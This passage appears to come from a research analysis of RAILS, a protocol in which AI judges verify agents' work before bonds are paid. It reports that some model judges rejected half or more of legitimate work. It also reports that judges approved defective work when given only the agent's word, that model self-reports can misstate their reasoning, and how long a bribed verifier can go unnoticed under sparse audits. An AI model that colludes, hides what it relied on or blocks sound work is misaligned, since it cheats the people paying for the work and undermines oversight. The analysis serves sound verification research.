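The main formal property of RAILS, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call soundness, is that no instruction to move a significant sum rests on evidence below the agreed minimum. As they acknowledge, the proof is short because the protocol excludes such evidence by definition. Soundness does not guarantee that the verdict is true. If Acme had forgotten to include the package check, the remaining four verifiers would all have passed the work on strong evidence. The settlement would still have been sound, but Acme would have paid the full fee for code that broke its rules.

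The property also depends on somebody classifying the evidence correctly, the contract containing the minimum that the parties meant to agree on, and the verifiers honestly declaring what they relied on. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a bribed verifier can leave the agent's report out of its declaration and the record of that job will look normal. To address this, RAILS rotates verifiers and audits some of their declarations. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's simulation, detecting collusion took a median of about 547 rounds when they audited 2% of cases, and about 46 when they audited 40%. If each round were one verdict on a $100 bond, a corrupt verifier could decide who kept almost $55,000 before being caught at the lower audit rate.

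A language model judge might also get its list wrong without any dishonesty, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what produced the answer. Withholding the agent's report from the judge would avoid this, but it can make the judge reject more good work, as happened with o4-mini.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine models as judges on 180 artificial cases in June 2026. When the agent's own report was the only evidence, the judges approved between 0% and 96.7% of defective work, depending on the judge. The four judges that approved no defective work approved only 41.7% to 50% of the legitimate work. If operators lost the bond whenever these four refused approval, α would be at least 50%, and no bond would work for the refund job. In matched cases with the same task, repair and wording, the agent's report contained nothing that could distinguish sound work from defective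 work, and no judge approved the sound work more often.

RAILS does not rule on work when the only support is the agent's own word. It therefore approved none of the defective work in this group, whichever model served as the judge, but it also did not approve the sound work in the matched cases. In a simulated market with thin evidence, no jobs cleared under a fixed requirement for evidence from protected hardware. Relaxing the requirement for small jobs allowed 40.7% to clear.

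The minimum can also exclude true evidence. In one group of cases, only an informal, unsigned note revealed the defect. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the defect in all but one case, while GPT-5.5 approved half of the cases. RAILS returned "unverifiable" every time. RAILS can send such a case to a human, but it applies the same minimum to that person's evidence, so the human's vote wouldn't count either. For appeals to correct this kind of error, the bond contract has to let the reviewer rely on evidence that the first verifier had to ignore.
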